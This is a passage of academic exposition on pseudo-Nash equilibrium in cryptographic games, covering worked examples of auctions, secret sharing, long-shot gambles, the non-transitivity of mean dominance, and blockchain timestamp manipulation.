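Psomas and colleagues add that finding a computational Nash equilibrium of this game would be hard. It would require knowing exactly how likely the best efficient attack is to succeed, but cryptography guarantees only that the probability is negligible. A negligible probability multiplied by 2^n can give almost any expected gain.

Dividing every payoff by 2^n would bring them all between −1 and 1 and make random play a computational Nash equilibrium, but it would also reduce Player 2's average to (3/4)^n, which is negligible. If Player 2 could also decline to play and earn 0, declining would then count as no worse than playing. Mean dominance gives the same answer on either scale, because multiplying both payoffs by the same positive number never changes which average is higher. This is an advantage, since the unit used for payoffs should not affect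 what the players do.

### An auction with hidden identities

The winner of a second-price auction is the highest bidder, who pays only as much as the runner-up bid, so bidding one's true value is always optimal. Psomas and colleagues add a reward for working out who values the item most, since knowing this might help in later auctions. The reward is a large amount R multiplied by how much the bidder's chance of naming that person exceeds that of a random guess. To protect identities, the auctioneer publishes all the committed bids in shuffled order and publicly opens only the second-highest one.

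Suppose the bidders' values are 50, 60 and 80. If everybody bids truthfully, the opened bid is 60, which does not belong to the person with the highest value. The bidder with value 50 could instead bid 1,000, win, and pay 80, for a loss of 30. The opened bid would then belong to the person with the highest value. The bidder still cannot tell whose bid it is in the ideal game, where the shuffle is truly random, but the real game uses a pseudorandom shuffle, which the bidder has a negligible chance of undoing. If that chance is 2^-n and R is 2^(2n), the expected reward is 2^n, far more than the loss of 30.

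Truthful bidding is therefore no longer a Nash equilibrium, but it is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. In almost any sample of feasible size, the overbidder averages −30 and a truthful bidder with the same value averages 0.

### Sharing a secret in a fixed number of rounds

Halpern and Teague's protocol for three selfish players has no fixed last round, because a player who knew which round was last would withhold their share in it. Psomas and colleagues set the probability α to 1/3, so each attempt reveals the secret with probability 1/27, and stop the protocol after about n attempts. A player earns 2^n if everybody learns the secret, 2^(n+1) + 2 if they alone learn it, and 1 if nobody learns it.

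The shortened protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The chance that all n attempts fail is (26/27)^n, or about 4 × 10^-17 at n = 1,000, so a feasible sample almost never includes a run that reaches the end. A player who withholds a share earlier learns the secret alone with probability 1/5 and otherwise ends the game without learning it. Withholding early is worth about 0.4 × 2^n, compared with 2^n for cooperating.

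The shortened protocol is not a computational Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues argue this by comparing it with a longer version that all three players follow, but equilibrium concerns deviations by one player. Their conclusion still holds, because a single player can gain by withholding the share in the last attempt. The gain there is about 2^n, and the chance of obtaining it is roughly (26/27)^n/26, so the expected gain is about

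(52/27)^n / 26,

which grows without limit.

This result depends on the exponential payoffs. With the payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 used earlier for secret sharing, withholding in the last attempt would gain only a negligible amount, and the shortened protocol would also be a computational Nash equilibrium. Players who reached the last attempt and could revise their plans would still withhold their shares, so the result does not refute the argument by backward induction. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium, like computational Nash equilibrium, is a test applied to a program before play begins.

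### Long shots and expected utility

Psomas and colleagues argue that a chance too small to appear in any feasible number of plays should not affect incentives. By this argument, it is reasonable to prefer a coin toss between 0 and 2 to a 2^-n chance of 2^(2n) when n is large. They also point out that truthful bids and random guesses seem to be the right predictions for real auctions and guessing games, even though neither is a Nash equilibrium once cryptography replaces the trusted party.

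Expected utility theory implies the opposite preference. In that theory, a utility of 2^(2n) means that the player would trade a sure 2^n for a 2^-n chance of the prize. Somebody who refuses this trade does not assign the prize that utility, so the remedy would be to correct the payoffs. If the corrected payoffs grow no faster than a power of n, computational Nash equilibrium already ignores the 2^-n chance, and on this view the new concept is unnecessary.

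Limited computing power does not fully justify the preference either. The long shot is statistically close to a sure 0, so even an observer with unlimited computing power would almost never see it win in polynomially many plays. The limit on sampling hides the gain. But if the rules state the odds and the prize, players do not have to play the lottery to learn about it. They can easily compute its expected value by multiplying 2^-n by 2^(2n).

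The order also ignores rare, very large losses. A strategy that earns 1 but loses 2^(2n) with probability 2^-n has a mean payoff of about −2^n, yet it dominates a sure payoff of 0.

The ranking can even depend on how an analyst describes the game, because the definition ranks families of gambles and a single pair of gambles belongs to many families. Suppose the long shot pays 2^80 with probability 2^-40. If the game is treated as fixed, its payoffs are bounded and the long shot dominates the coin, because a growing sample eventually exceeds 2^40 plays and the prize appears. The same long shot loses to the same coin when the game is treated as the fortieth member of the family described above.

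The case for ignoring long shots is strongest when the long shot is breaking a cryptographic scheme, because nobody knows the probability of success and an expected gain computed from it would be a guess. The case is much weaker when the odds are part of the rules, but mean dominance treats both situations the same way.

### The order is not transitive

A rational player's preferences are usually assumed to be transitive, so someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Mean dominance is not transitive in general, because each comparison may use its own sample size, and Psomas and colleagues do not claim that it is.

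Consider a payoff Z_n with n possible prizes. For k from 1 to n, prize k has size n^(3k) and probability n^(−2k). Odd-numbered prizes are losses and even-numbered ones are gains. If no prize comes up, Z_n is 0. The first four prizes at n = 10 are as follows.

| Prize | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −10^3 | 10^-2 | −10 |
| +10^6 | 10^-4 | +100 |
| −10^9 | 10^-6 | −1,000 |
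| +10^12 | 10^-8 | +10,000 |

In 1,000 samples, the first prize comes up about ten times and the second has only about a 10% chance of coming up at all, so the average is usually around −10. In 100,000 samples, the second prize comes up about ten times and the third probably doesn't come up, so the average is usually around +90. Each further hundredfold increase in the sample reverses the sign again. Exceptions become rarer as n grows.

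Mean dominance requires only one suitable sample size for each c. The average is negative at some arbitrarily large sample sizes, so a sure 0 dominates Z. It is large and positive at other arbitrarily large sizes, so Z dominates a sure 1. But a sure 0 does not dominate a sure 1, so the order is not transitive. Requiring a small lead at every sufficiently large power of n would exclude this example.

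The theorems still hold, because equilibrium only requires comparing the prescribed strategy with each deviation separately, without combining those comparisons. For fixed games with bounded payoffs, the order follows the means and is transitive. In other games, mean dominance can be used to test deviations, but it cannot represent a player's preferences over all the available strategies.

### Assumptions about behaviour

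The transfer theorem relies on what Psomas and colleagues call *state-of-the-world* assumptions, for example that one-way functions exist. Such an assumption is true or false whatever the players do. Many protocols rely on *behavioural* assumptions instead. A blockchain, for example, keeps a reliable public record only if honest participants control most of the computing power or most of the currency at stake. A game theorist cannot assume such honesty, because equilibrium analysis is supposed to predict whether players follow the rules.

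Suppose a miner, who adds blocks to a blockchain, earns 10 for finishing a task quickly and 3 for finishing it slowly, and that working quickly costs 9. The payment depends on how long the task took according to the blocks' timestamps. If the timestamps are accurate, working slowly nets 3 and working quickly nets 1, so the miner works slowly. But on some blockchains miners can manipulate the timestamps, so the miner can work slowly, make the task look quick and earn 10. This deviation has no counterpart in an ideal game with accurate timestamps, so no simulator exists and the theorem does not apply.

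A protocol that needs an honest majority can still satisfy the theorem's condition. If there are many equal participants and only one deviates, the rest form an honest majority, so the protocol remains secure. The condition gives no protection when one player controls most of the computing power or when several players deviate together. The miner gains 7 points from false timestamps in every play. A few samples would reveal this gain, so it is rightly a reason to deviate under pseudo-Nash equilibrium.
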